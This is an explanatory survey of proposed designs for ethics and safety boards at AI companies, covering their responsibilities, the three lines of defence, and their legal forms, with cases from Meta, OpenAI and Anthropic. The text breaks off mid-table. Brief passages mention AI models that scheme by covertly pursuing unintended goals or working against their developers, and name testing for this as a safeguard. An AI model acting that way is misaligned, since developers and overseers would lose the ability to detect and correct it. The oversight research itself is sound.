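# Proposals for designing ethics and safety boards at AI companies

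## Oversight bodies at AI companies and the proposals for designing them

An oversight body at an AI company is a standing group that checks the company's conduct on ethics or safety. The simplest kind is a committee of employees who review products before launch. The most elaborate are separate legal entities that have a contract with the company or hold shares in it. Since 2019, academics, consultants and research institutes have published designs for these bodies. The designs differ considerably in ambition but address mostly the same questions: what the body is for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it votes, whether it can hold back a model, and who funds it.

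### How an AI company is governed

Shareholders own a company and elect its board of directors. The board sets strategic priorities, oversees risk and can replace the chief executive, who runs the company with the other senior managers. Directors owe the company fiduciary duties, which legally oblige them to act in its best interest. In a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose, directors must also weigh that purpose against the shareholders' returns.

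Many directors work part-time and get most of their information from the managers they supervise. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) argues that directors therefore need an independent ally in the company. An internal audit department can be one such ally, and an ethics board can be another.

A company can add an oversight body at several points in this structure. It can form an internal board, a group of employees under management's control. An article in Fortune (2022) recommends that a member of the executive committee, ideally the chief risk officer, chair such a group. The board of directors can also assign the task to a committee of its own members, which exercises part of the directors' power. Or the company can contract with a separate legal entity, an external board. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, works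 roughly this way. *Five Considerations for Companies Setting up Digital Ethics Advisory Boards*, by the business consultancy BSR, also describes hybrids, in which a fixed group of employees calls in outside experts as needed.

The remaining option puts the oversight body above the board of directors. A trust can hold a special class of shares that carries the right to elect directors, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does. The trustees' main power is electing directors, who then have the usual authority over management.

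Some names for these bodies, such as "ethics board" and "safety board", describe a task, while others, such as "board committee" and "trust", describe a legal position. An ethics board promotes ethical behaviour by the company on matters that can include privacy, fairness or military contracts as well as dangerous models. A safety board has the narrower job of judging whether a model is safe enough to train, use or release. A board committee or a trust could take on either task. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, is a board committee that does the work of a safety board.

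### From ethics committees to review boards, 2019 to 2021

The first substantial design document was *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees*, a 2019 white paper by Steven Tiell, Ronald Sandler and John Basl from the consulting firm Accenture and the Ethics Institute at Northeastern University. It was meant for any organisation that handles data, from banks to social services. They argued that legal compliance was not enough, because the law lagged behind the technology. They also argued that a committee suited a field without settled rules, because its members could pool technical, legal and ethical knowledge and build up precedents case by case.

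Tiell and his co-authors wrote that no data or AI ethics committee yet had an established record of success, so they looked to other fields for models. In the United States, an institutional review board must approve federally funded research on human subjects before it begins. Committees for embryonic stem-cell research are a closer parallel for AI, since no federal law requires them. Research institutions set them up under guidelines that the National Academies wrote in the absence of federal rules.

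The white paper derives five groups of questions from these models: why the committee exists, which values and principles guide it, who sits on it, where it stands in the organisation and with what powers, and what procedures it follows. The possible powers range from voluntary consultation, where the committee only makes recommendations, to compulsory consultation, where it can stop a product launch until the company has dealt with the ethical problems. The white paper recommends no particular form, though Tiell and his co-authors thought the stronger version might suit only sensitive projects with wide effects and could be a burden elsewhere.

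Sara Jordan, then at Virginia Tech, thought it was time to propose a committee. Her white paper, *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019), which she described as preliminary, compared three existing models: review boards for human subjects, committees for animal research, and biosafety committees for work with recombinant DNA. She judged the biosafety committee the best match because it deals with the research whose science is least certain and scales its scrutiny to the risk.

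Her scheme sorts AI projects into four risk groups. A project in group 1, such as a game that adjusts itself to the player, broadly needs only a notice to the committee. The committee must approve group 2 projects, such as autocorrect and diagnostic software for physicians, before work starts. Projects in groups 3 and 4 can go up to a federal committee, which Congress would have to authorise. The local committee has at least seven members, one of them from outside the institution.

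This proposal was much more specific than anything before it, but its details show the limits of its analogy with biosafety. Biosafety committees can use known properties of an organism, such as its infectious dose and routes of spread, but no comparable measurements existed for how far a system interferes with human decision-making and welfare, which Jordan's groups depend on. Her example for group 3 comes from a science-fiction film, and her example for group 4 is a self-replicating superintelligence. The design also suits a university, which already has review committees and a responsible official, better than a company that has to meet a launch date.

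*Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) surveys nine types of actor who can influence corporate governance, which it defines broadly as the way people manage, operate, regulate and finance corporations. Three are inside the company (managers, workers and investors) and six are outside it (business partners and competitors, industry consortia, nonprofits, the public, the media and governments). In this survey, setting up an ethics committee is one of many measures that managers can take.

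The survey's cases matter for board design because they show companies changing course under other kinds of pressure. In 2018 Google's management withdrew from Project Maven, a US Department of Defense project to classify drone video, after press coverage and protests by its workers. A board without legal power may still be able to create such pressure by publishing its advice or resigning. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research organisation behind the survey, has withdrawn one claim used in the survey to argue for the importance of companies, that corporate AI researchers publish more than academics. Academics publish substantially more.

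### The five questions of Schuett, Reuel and Carlier

Schuett and colleagues wrote their 2023 preprint for the developers of the most advanced models. They had two public failures in mind. Google had shut down an external AI council a week after announcing it, and most of the ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers for the police, had resigned. They found that the 2019 white paper lacked breadth and depth, and they narrowed the board's purpose. They judge each design choice by how it affects the board's ability to reduce risks to society, above all threats to the lives and physical safety of large numbers of people. They largely exclude financial loss and damage to the company's reputation.

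The 2024 journal version covers the same five questions as the preprint, but some of its answers differ. The table below is based on the journal version.

| Question | What the company has to settle |
|---|---|
| What responsibilities should the board have? | Advising leadership; overseeing development and deployment; interpreting ethics principles; acting against extreme risks; selecting members of the board of directors |
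| What should its legal structure be? | Separate legal entity or part of the company; whether it has committees or liaisons of its own |
| Who should sit on it? | How members join and leave; their number, expertise, working hours and pay |
| How should it make decisions? | Majority, quorum and other voting rules; whether the company has a legal duty to follow the result |
| What resources does it need? | Money and its source; information; outside expertise |

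The list of responsibilities changed most between the two versions. Of the preprint's six responsibilities, the journal version's main list omits three (supporting risk assessments, reviewing the company's risk management, and serving as a contact point for whistleblowers). It adds acting against extreme risks and selecting directors. Events explain at least part of the change. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several of them then had to leave the board. Schuett and colleagues took this as proof of how much the choice of directors matters. By then, Anthropic had also shown that a trust could select directors.

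The journal version also narrows the definition of an ethics board. The preprint defines it as a collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, and Schuett and colleagues later add a defining function, advising and monitoring the board of directors. Their own examples fit this awkwardly, since Meta's Oversight Board mostly decides what happens to individual posts and the trustees at Anthropic elect directors. The preprint's definition describes the existing bodies better, although it excludes very little.

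For each question, Schuett and colleagues list the options and discuss how each would help or hinder the reduction of risk. They do not rank complete designs because they think most choices depend on the company's circumstances. Their discussion does show some preferences, however. For instance, they would rather a board receive its money indirectly than straight from the company, and they call the design of Anthropic's trust highly commendable. A company that followed all of these preferences would end up with a fairly independent board.

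The framework adds a heading for resources and drops the white paper's heading for standards. Tiell and his co-authors devoted a group of questions to the values and principles behind a committee's judgements. Schuett and colleagues treat interpreting principles as one possible responsibility, and their five questions do not include how much risk is too much, although they say in the preprint that setting such thresholds is extremely difficult. This is a serious gap for a safety board, because members who agree on every fact about a model can still disagree on whether to release it.

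Their central claim for ethics boards is modest. They write that a board has no original role in the company, and that most boards support or duplicate work someone else already does. The case for having one is that it adds a layer of defence, on the principle of defence in depth, where several imperfect checks together stop more than any one of them would. In the journal version's conclusion, they call this a "safety net".

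How much protection an extra layer of oversight adds depends on whether it fails independently of the others. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's own review misses one serious hazard in ten, and that an ethics board working from its own evidence misses one in five. If these failures are independent, both miss the same hazard one time in fifty. If the board reads only a summary of the company's review, it can't catch what the review missed, and one hazard in ten still gets through. The board's access to information is therefore as important as its voting rules. Schuett and colleagues add that the extra layer could also do harm, because other teams might assess risks less carefully if they expect the board to catch their mistakes.

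They also acknowledge that their list of design choices is incomplete and that they do not address who would oversee a powerful ethics board, beyond suggesting that a central organisation could oversee several boards. They hold that most of a board's value depends on its members and their willingness to pursue its mission, which no charter can guarantee.

### Blueprints since 2024

Some later work examines how review boards operate. In *Investigating algorithm review boards for organizational responsible artificial intelligence governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 technical contributors at a variety of organisations. They confirmed that such boards exist in finance and found extensive use of them in health care. This is useful evidence that organisations can run such boards routinely, but weaker evidence about frontier developers, where one decision can concern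 the company's main product.

The 2025 proposals address areas that earlier designs had covered only briefly, including the use of a model inside the company that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that the most advanced systems will be used first within the companies that develop them, and possibly only there. A board that meets only before a public release would review these systems too late or not at all. The report recommends two bodies, an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team, to supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's safety policies. Like Schuett and colleagues, Stix and colleagues present oversight as one of several safeguards, alongside tests for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend),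 limits on access, disclosure to government, and emergency plans.

*SCOR* (2025), a general framework for responsible AI, includes a veto over deployments, but only in an invented scenario about a software company. It also cites the software maker SAP, which has both an external advisory board and an internal committee.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) is a blueprint for a single national project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. It is not a plan for a company, but it has the most developed safety board of the group. Technical experts under civilian leadership would sit on the board. To resume training after a pause, the project's engineers would have to present a safety case, a documented argument that resuming would not pose intolerable risks. The blueprint also supplies the standard of judgement that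 the five questions leave out, by calling for thresholds, fixed in advance, beyond which work must stop until effective safeguards are in place.

### The trade-off between power and consent

A company usually has to agree to its own oversight. This is a problem for every design in the series, because the features that would make a board effective also make a company reluctant to create it. An internal board gets information easily and understands how the company works, but management can dissolve it or dismiss its members. An external board is harder to silence and can hold enforceable rights. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept an external board, because the company would lose some of its own independence. They note in the preprint that the law may also restrict how much power a company can hand over.

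The published safety policies of AI developers fit this prediction fairly well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the policies of twelve developers. Only Anthropic had a clear oversight body outside its board of directors, and ten of the twelve scored zero on that item. Only three had more than minimal board-level risk oversight. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90%, and Anthropic, which had no designated risk committee, scored 25%. The scores cover only what developers wrote in their safety frameworks, so they could miss a body that a company describes elsewhere. They also don't show motives, since a company might leave out an external board to protect its power or because it believes its internal checks are sufficient.

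Despite this reluctance, Anthropic and Meta have each given an outside body real authority over a limited matter. Anthropic's can elect directors, and Meta's can make decisions about content. Neither body has a general right to decide which models the company may release.

Tiell and his co-authors let the organisation decide how much power its committee has, which avoids the conflict but permits a very weak committee. Schuett and colleagues point to pressure that needs no legal authority, such as public statements, resignations and protests by employees, but these work only if somebody outside the board cares enough to react. Jordan's scheme relies on Congress for a federal committee above the local ones, and the centralised AGI blueprint relies on it for the board's own authority. A board with a mandate from Congress would not depend on a company's goodwill, but legislators would first have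 to agree to create it.

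## What responsibilities the proposals give a board

A 2023 preprint by Schuett and colleagues lists six responsibilities a board could have, and a board could take on several at once. The preprint uses "responsibility" broadly, to cover a board's purpose, rights and duties. The table below follows the preprint and fills in a few steps that it leaves open.

| Responsibility | What the board receives | What it produces | Who acts on the result |
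|---|---|---|---|
| Advising the board of directors | Plans for research, products, partnerships and fundraising | Strategic advice | The directors |
| Overseeing releases and publications | Models and papers awaiting release, with any existing risk reviews | General release rules and opinions on single cases | Management or the directors |
| Supporting risk assessments | Lists of hazards, risk estimates, test results | Corrections, tests of its own, commissioned audits | The assessment team and the directors |
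| Reviewing risk management | Internal policies and interviews with staff | A report on which practices fail | The chief risk officer and the directors |
| Interpreting ethics principles | A principle and a project that may violate it | A ruling or a proposed amendment | Project teams and management |
| Receiving whistleblowers' reports | An employee's confidential report | A report to the directors and advice to the employee | The directors, who take it up with management |

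### Advice and release decisions

An ethics board can advise on the largest decisions a company makes. It might argue for more safety research, or warn that a new investor who cares mainly about profit will gradually pull the company away from its mission. This advice only matters if the company's directors listen, and Schuett and colleagues expect it to have more influence if the board can speak directly to the directors and the directors know enough about risk to follow up. The company also has to ask for the advice. Members of Axon's ethics board resigned after the company announced a plan for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board.

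Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, argue that a company should have to respond publicly to non-binding recommendations. Both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, so they are defending a model they belong to. But the rule would be a small burden, and it would stop a company from quietly ignoring advice. It would not have helped Axon's board, since Axon never asked for the advice.

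A board can oversee releases by writing general rules and by reviewing individual cases. Its rules might require the company to offer a model through an online interface instead of publishing it, so that staff can check who the customers are and cut off those who misuse it. Or they might require a staged release, in which the company puts out a smaller version first and watches for misuse, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. In individual cases, the board reviews particular models and research papers, much as an institutional review board reviews experiments on people.

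A part-time board can write general rules, but reviewing individual cases is harder because members need technical expertise and enough time before launch. The effect of these reviews depends on whether the board can hold back a release or only object to it.

### Assessing models and reviewing the company's methods

In a risk assessment, a company identifies hazards, estimates how likely and severe they are, and judges whether it can accept them. A board could look for hazards missing from the company's list, question the estimates, try to get past a model's safety filter, or hire outside testers.

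In November 2026 OpenAI gave part of this work to four outside organisations, which it named "embedded assessors". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research, for example, will study whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. This is probably more technical access than a part-time ethics board could use.

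In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks conversations with employees matter because employees can point out what an assessor has overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

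When a board reviews risk management, it assesses whether the company's methods for finding and reducing risk work, rather than assessing a single model. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which assess whether a company follows its own safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework, as the company applies it, is good enough to control the risks.

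A company can comply fully with a weak framework. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide. A board reviewing compliance with such a framework would have little to check. Schuett and colleagues also warn that reviewing risk management takes a lot of time and requires expertise that most ethics board members don't have.

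### Principles and whistleblowers

Ethics principles are usually too vague to settle a specific case, so a board could be responsible for interpreting them. For example, Google's principles included "be socially beneficial", and a board could rule that releasing an easily misused model would violate that principle. Such rulings matter more if the principles are public and employees care about them. If the company uses its principles mainly for publicity, the board's interpretations will mostly serve that purpose too.

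Yoshino and Lemos add that a company must not be able to change the standards whenever they become inconvenient. They suggest using a charter the company has committed to in advance, or international human rights law, which their own board applies. Human rights law can guide decisions about speech, but it doesn't set a limit on how good at hacking a model can be before releasing it becomes unacceptable, so a safety board would also need technical thresholds.

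The last responsibility is to help employees who discover misconduct. Suppose an engineer finds a severe safety flaw, and the research lead threatens to fire her if she speaks up. An ethics board could take her report in confidence and bring it to the directors. It could also advise her on finding a lawyer, or on going to a government agency or the press. She may trust the board more than she trusts management. Since the board is part of the company or under contract to it, she can also discuss sensitive technical details with less risk of spreading them.

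A board can handle whistleblower reports well only if employees know about it and trust it, and if at least one member has relevant experience. Schuett and colleagues find this role very promising but warn that it could easily make things worse. Boise State Public Radio reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, one of its safety assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI has secrets to protect, and its assessors are there to evaluate safety rather than receive complaints, but an ethics board under a similar rule could not promise a whistleblower confidentiality.

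### The three lines of defence

In a bank, other people already do much of the work that these proposals give a board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) takes the usual way of dividing this work and applies it to AI companies.

The first line is the research and product teams, which create the risks and have to manage them. The executive in charge of research or products is ultimately responsible for this work. The second line is the risk, legal and compliance staff, who support the first line and challenge its work. A chief risk officer is solely accountable for the risk management process, and reports to the chief executive and to a risk committee, a group of directors who oversee risk.

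The third line is internal audit, a department that checks whether the first two lines are doing their jobs. Its head, the chief audit executive, reports to the board of directors, typically through an audit committee. The directors therefore hear from the chief risk officer how large the risks are, and from the chief audit executive how far they can trust that account.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, gives internal audit three tasks at an AI developer: finding risk practices that don't work, giving the directors a more accurate picture, and receiving whistleblowers' reports. These overlap heavily with three of an ethics board's six responsibilities. Schuett, who also co-wrote the ethics board design, suggests in an earlier paper that an ethics board independent of management could do third-line work, typically in addition to internal audit.

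*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is expensive, can delay a release, and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Auditing governance costs less and its findings stay valid longer, but it may miss bad practice at a company whose paperwork is good. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had written risk registers and incident policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

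Other industries have a lot of experience with the three lines model. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Popularity is weak evidence that the model works, and Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit by itself is somewhat better, although it measures only perceived risk. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units did.

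The model also has known weaknesses. First-line staff often gain more from profits than from caution, and second-line staff may see only what the first line chooses to show them. Senior managers can influence the auditors informally, and few people know both auditing and AI.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, raises a broader doubt about borrowing from mature industries. He thinks a mature understanding of AI risks could take decades, so companies should adopt rough practices early and revise them often. This is a good reason not to copy a bank's rulebook, but a weaker objection to internal audit, because auditors can check a provisional policy too. Karnofsky wants critics to ask how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve open questions, and an internal auditor could answer both.

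The bodies that AI companies create don't always fit these categories. The framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, describes a Frontier AI Governance Board of four senior officials who review safety protocols and risk assessments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave G42 25% for having a chief risk officer, because it has similar roles, and 0% for having a committee that advises management on risk. Someone looking for an internal safety board would probably have counted G42's board as one.

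### Whether a second check is worth its cost

If internal audit already reviews a company's risk management, an ethics board that does the same adds interviews, meetings and delay. Schuett and colleagues accept that the board would then add little, but say it could add a lot at a company without internal audit. They defend the overlap by arguing that efficiency matters less when the stakes are high. Schuett reaches the same view in the paper on the three lines, which argues that duplicated work can waste labour but can also close gaps, and that companies should err towards too much coverage of catastrophic risks.

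This defence assumes that adding a second check doesn't weaken the first. Schuett and colleagues warn that it might, since other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board. How much this matters depends on how good the board is. Suppose again that a company's own review misses 10% of hazards, and an independent board misses 20%. Together they miss 2%. The company's reviewers would have to miss 50% of hazards before the two checks together missed 10%, as the company did without the board.

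A weak board leaves much less room for reviewers to relax. Suppose the reviewers miss 10% of hazards and the board, which has time only for a quick check, misses 80%. Together they miss 8%, a small improvement. If the reviewers relax and start to miss 12.5%, the combined rate returns to 10%, and if they miss any more, the company is less safe than it was without a board. In general, the break-even point is the reviewers' original miss rate divided by the board's miss rate. Schuett and colleagues think clear expectations and suitable incentives could limit the problem. A company could start by telling its teams exactly what the board does not check.

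Directors can also receive too many reports. Schuett describes "assurance fatigue", which can set in when several groups check the same company without coordinating. He recommends that the groups use the same terms and risk thresholds, combine their reports where appropriate, and share information. Using the same terms does no harm, but each group should still gather some of its own evidence.

The objection that a safety board would duplicate internal audit is strongest for reviewing risk management and receiving whistleblowers' reports. Internal audit can report directly to the directors, and its full-time staff can get to know the company well. The objection is much weaker for release decisions. Auditors who helped decide on a release could not impartially audit that decision later, and Gomez and colleagues raise the same concern about auditors who check controls they recently helped design.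 A company with a good audit department therefore has more reason to create a safety board for release decisions than for reviewing risk management.

### An example: a disputed cyber evaluation

A hypothetical company has an internal audit department and a safety board independent of management. The company rates cyber risk on a three-tier scale like the one in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. A model in tier 2 can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model can reach tier 3 by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The company decided in advance that breaking into 5 of 20 test systems would indicate tier 3.

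The research team, in the first line, runs the test on a new model and reports that it broke into 3 systems. The team proposes to release the model in three weeks with tier 2 safeguards. But a security firm the team hired used better tools and got the model into 7 systems. The research lead objects that the firm gave the model hints.

The chief risk officer's staff, in the second line, repeat the test with the firm's tools and without hints. The model breaks into 4 systems, just short of the threshold. A further attempt with better tools might succeed more often, so this result doesn't show that the model can't reach the threshold. For the same reason, OpenAI treats a single attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound. The chief risk officer sends all three results to the safety board, with the objections to each.

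Internal auditors check whether the people who built the model also graded it and whether anyone left out inconvenient results, but they do not choose the tier. They cannot do this thoroughly before the launch date. Gomez and colleagues say even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, up to half of the roughly 110 days they cite as the usual gap between major releases. The auditors therefore check only the test records. They find that the research team discarded successful attacks on two further systems as technical errors, without recording why. If those attacks count, the team's own result was 5. The chief audit executive reports this to the audit committee and the safety board.

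The safety board now has to judge what the company should do while the facts are uncertain. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, and the safety board applies the same rule. It recommends tier 3 safeguards, such as offering the model's cyber functions only to customers the company has vetted. If the safety board can only advise, the chief executive makes the decision. The chief risk officer can take a disagreement to the risk committee, whose directors can also read the auditors' findings and the safety board's reasons.

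After the release, the research and product teams run the safeguards and the chief risk officer's staff monitor them. Internal audit completes its full review and checks that the safeguards work in practice.

The main duplication is that the chief risk officer and the safety board both judge how dangerous the model is. The company has a reason to accept this, because the chief risk officer reports to a chief executive who may want to launch on time. But the safety board also depended on the research team's decision to hire a security firm. If the team had left the safety board to find any problems, the only result on file might have been 3 out of 20, and nobody would have had a reason to question it.

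## Legal forms an oversight body can take

In the cyber example, the safety board could recommend tier 3 safeguards, but the chief executive could refuse them. A different legal form might have given the board more power. An oversight body can use authority delegated by managers or directors, rely on a contract with the company, or hold shares that let it elect directors. These forms differ in who can take away the body's power and in what a court would do if the company ignored the body.

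The table compares six forms under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated. It shows the usual arrangement, but a charter, contract or trust deed can change most of the entries.

| Form | Who creates it | Who can dissolve it | What gives its decisions force | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal committee of employees | Management | Management or the board of directors | Management's instructions to staff | Discipline for staff, but no lawsuit |
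| Board committee | The board of directors | The board of directors | The directors' own legal power | Dismissal of managers who disobey; shareholder lawsuits |
| External board under contract | The company and the board's founders | The board's own directors; the company can also end the contract | The contract | Damages, or sometimes a court order |
| Purpose trust with an operating company | The company | Whoever the trust deed names | The company's agreement to follow decisions | The same as for a contract, plus lawsuits against trustees who misuse trust assets |
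| Nonprofit that controls the developer | The nonprofit's founders | Its own directors, under a state attorney general's supervision | The right to choose the developer's directors | New directors at the developer |
| Trust with a special share | The company, through its charter and a trust agreement | Whoever those documents name | The share's voting rights | A court ruling on who the lawful directors are |

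### Committees of employees and of directors

An internal board can be a permanent team or a committee whose members mostly have other jobs in the company. Schuett and colleagues put DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, which played a key role in the release of the protein-structure model AlphaFold, in the second category. Either way, the board's decisions bind other staff only because management tells them to comply. Management can change its mind about a particular launch without breaking any legal promise, so nobody can sue.

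A board committee has a much stronger legal position. Delaware's General Corporation Law lets a board of directors give a committee of one or more directors nearly all of its power. The main exceptions are changes to the bylaws and matters that need a shareholder vote, such as most mergers. Releasing a model is not an exception, so the directors could require the committee's approval for every launch. A chief executive who launched a model without that approval would be disobeying the company's own decision, and the directors could dismiss him. Shareholders can also sue directors who knowingly fail to oversee serious risks, although they rarely win.

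When directors give an oversight committee power by resolution, they can normally take it back with another resolution. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has some protection against this because OpenAI's agreements with state attorneys general also cover the committee. A company without such an agreement could write its committee into its charter, which the directors cannot change without a shareholder vote.

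Only directors can vote on a committee that exercises the board's power. A company that wants a virologist or a security researcher to vote has to make that person a director. Otherwise the expert can only advise. Delaware law gives directors some reason to listen, since it protects those who rely in good faith on advice from well-chosen experts.

Any of these bodies can also have committees and liaisons. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board could have a permanent committee for model releases and a temporary one for an upcoming merger. It could also send members as liaisons to meetings of research teams or the board of directors. Liaisons could especially help an external board, which usually knows little about how the company works. Schuett and colleagues expect only larger boards to need such arrangements, since each extra committee adds friction.

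### How much power directors can hand over

Delaware law gives a company's board of directors the power to direct its business unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Courts have used this rule against directors who tried to limit their successors' powers. In *Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a takeover defence that, in some circumstances, newly elected directors could not have removed for six months. The court objected that this would stop them from using their full power to manage the company.

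If a contract gave an outside safety board a veto over every product, a shareholder could argue that the directors had given up their responsibility to run the company. A narrower contract, such as a promise not to release a model before a review, would be legally safer. It looks fairly similar to other agreements that companies routinely sign to limit what they can do, such as loans that forbid further borrowing.

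The charter is a more secure legal basis. Under Delaware law, it can give some of the directors' powers to other people, but those people also take on the duties that go with the powers. If a charter gave a safety board the final decision on releases, its members could be sued over those decisions much as directors can. The company would probably have to insure them, and some good candidates would still refuse to serve.

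Since 2024, Delaware has also allowed a company to agree with a shareholder to get a named person's or body's consent before taking specified actions. An external board could therefore hold a single share and sign such an agreement. This would give the board a veto over those actions without the company having to amend its charter, though the agreement could not do anything that the charter could not lawfully do.

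### Why a contract cannot stop a release

The simplest external board is a separate nonprofit or company that has a contract with the developer. Schuett and colleagues write that its members can be directors of the new entity, contractors to that entity, or contractors to the developer. Contracting directly with the developer leaves members more exposed, because the company they are supposed to check can end their contracts.

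If the developer promises not to release a model until the external board approves it, then releases the model without approval, the board can sue for breach of contract. A court would usually award damages, the sum that puts the board where it would have been if the developer had kept its promise. But the board itself has lost very little. If the model helps someone attack a hospital, the loss falls on the hospital and its patients, who did not sign the contract.

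The contract can deal with this by setting damages in advance. The sum has to be a reasonable estimate of the loss, because American courts refuse to enforce a payment that only punishes. It may also be too small to deter a breach. If the contract sets damages of $20 million and a three-month delay would cost the developer $100 million in sales, the developer saves $80 million by breaking its promise.

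A developer that breaks its contract with an external board can face a court order as well as contractual liability, so Schuett and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that such liability is the worst legal consequence. When money would be a poor remedy, a court can order a company to keep its promise and fine it if it disobeys. The contract could state that an unapproved release would cause irreparable harm, and Delaware courts often give weight to such a clause.

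A court order still has practical limits. To get one, the external board has to learn about the release beforehand, find lawyers and persuade a judge, possibly within days. Even then, the company could release the model anyway and face penalties. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, a later order cannot recall the copies.

The rules for ending the contract matter as much as the remedy. If the developer can leave with 90 days' notice and expects the oversight body to object to a launch six months away, it can end the contract before the launch. A fixed term of several years would prevent this until the term runs out.

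### Meta's trust and company

Schuett and colleagues describe Meta's Oversight Board as two separate entities, a purpose trust and a limited liability company (LLC), which shields its owners from its debts. Meta funds the trust, and the trust funds the LLC. Meta also appoints the trustees, who manage the LLC and appoint the board's members. The members have contracts with the LLC and provide their services to Facebook and Instagram through it.

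This structure puts some distance between Meta and the people who judge its decisions. A manager who dislikes a ruling can't dismiss the members who made it, because their contracts are with the LLC. Meta also can't take back money it has irrevocably given to the trust. The trustees have to spend that money on the trust's purpose, and a court can hold them to this. Unlike an ordinary trust, a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who would notice if trustees misused the money and could sue, so its deed needs to give someone else the right to enforce it.

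The Oversight Board's trust protects its money and staff but does less to make Meta follow its rulings, which are binding because Meta agreed to follow them. If Meta refused, the board would have the same legal problem as any external board with a contract. Meta also keeps some influence by choosing trustees and making later payments to the trust.

An AI developer could copy the structure of Meta's Oversight Board by having an LLC employ safety experts to review its models. But late compliance would be a more serious problem for an AI developer than it is for Meta. If Meta restores a deleted post a month late, the ruling still has most of its effect. A developer that publishes a dangerous model a month before its safety board finishes the review can't repair the breach by complying later.

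### A nonprofit in control

A nonprofit can control a developer by holding the right to choose its directors. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, is a nonprofit that appoints the directors of the for-profit company that develops and sells OpenAI's models. If those directors ignore the foundation's view of safety, it can replace them without first proving a breach of contract.

A nonprofit has no shareholders to complain if its directors neglect its purpose. In the United States, enforcing that purpose falls mainly to state attorneys general, who can sue over the misuse of charitable assets. Their power covers the whole organisation, including a decision to dissolve it or sell its stake. But attorneys general have many other duties and may lack the technical staff to judge whether a model is safe.

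The nonprofit's directors often also sit on the developer's board, which gives them better information but means they partly oversee themselves. Legal control may also give them limited power in practice. OpenAI's nonprofit directors used their clear authority to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned within days after most employees threatened to leave.

### Anthropic's duties and share classes

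Anthropic gave a trust the power to elect directors instead of creating a nonprofit parent. The company is also a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

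This duty gives directors a lot of freedom. Delaware courts accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a choice that at least some people of sound judgement would approve. Members of the public can't sue to enforce the duty, but shareholders can if they together own at least 2% of the company or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million. At the offering price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares.

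The duty therefore does more to protect directors who want to be cautious than to restrain those who don't. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit purpose. But directors could also defend a decision to press ahead as a reasonable balance. In HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, similarly expects the real test to come when the public benefit is costly.

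Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make directors use this freedom well. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a common law trust that supplements the ordinary public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the trust has five trustees and that its rules insulate them from any financial interest in the company.

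The registration statement describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; generally has no other votes | No |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own, called Founder LLC | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
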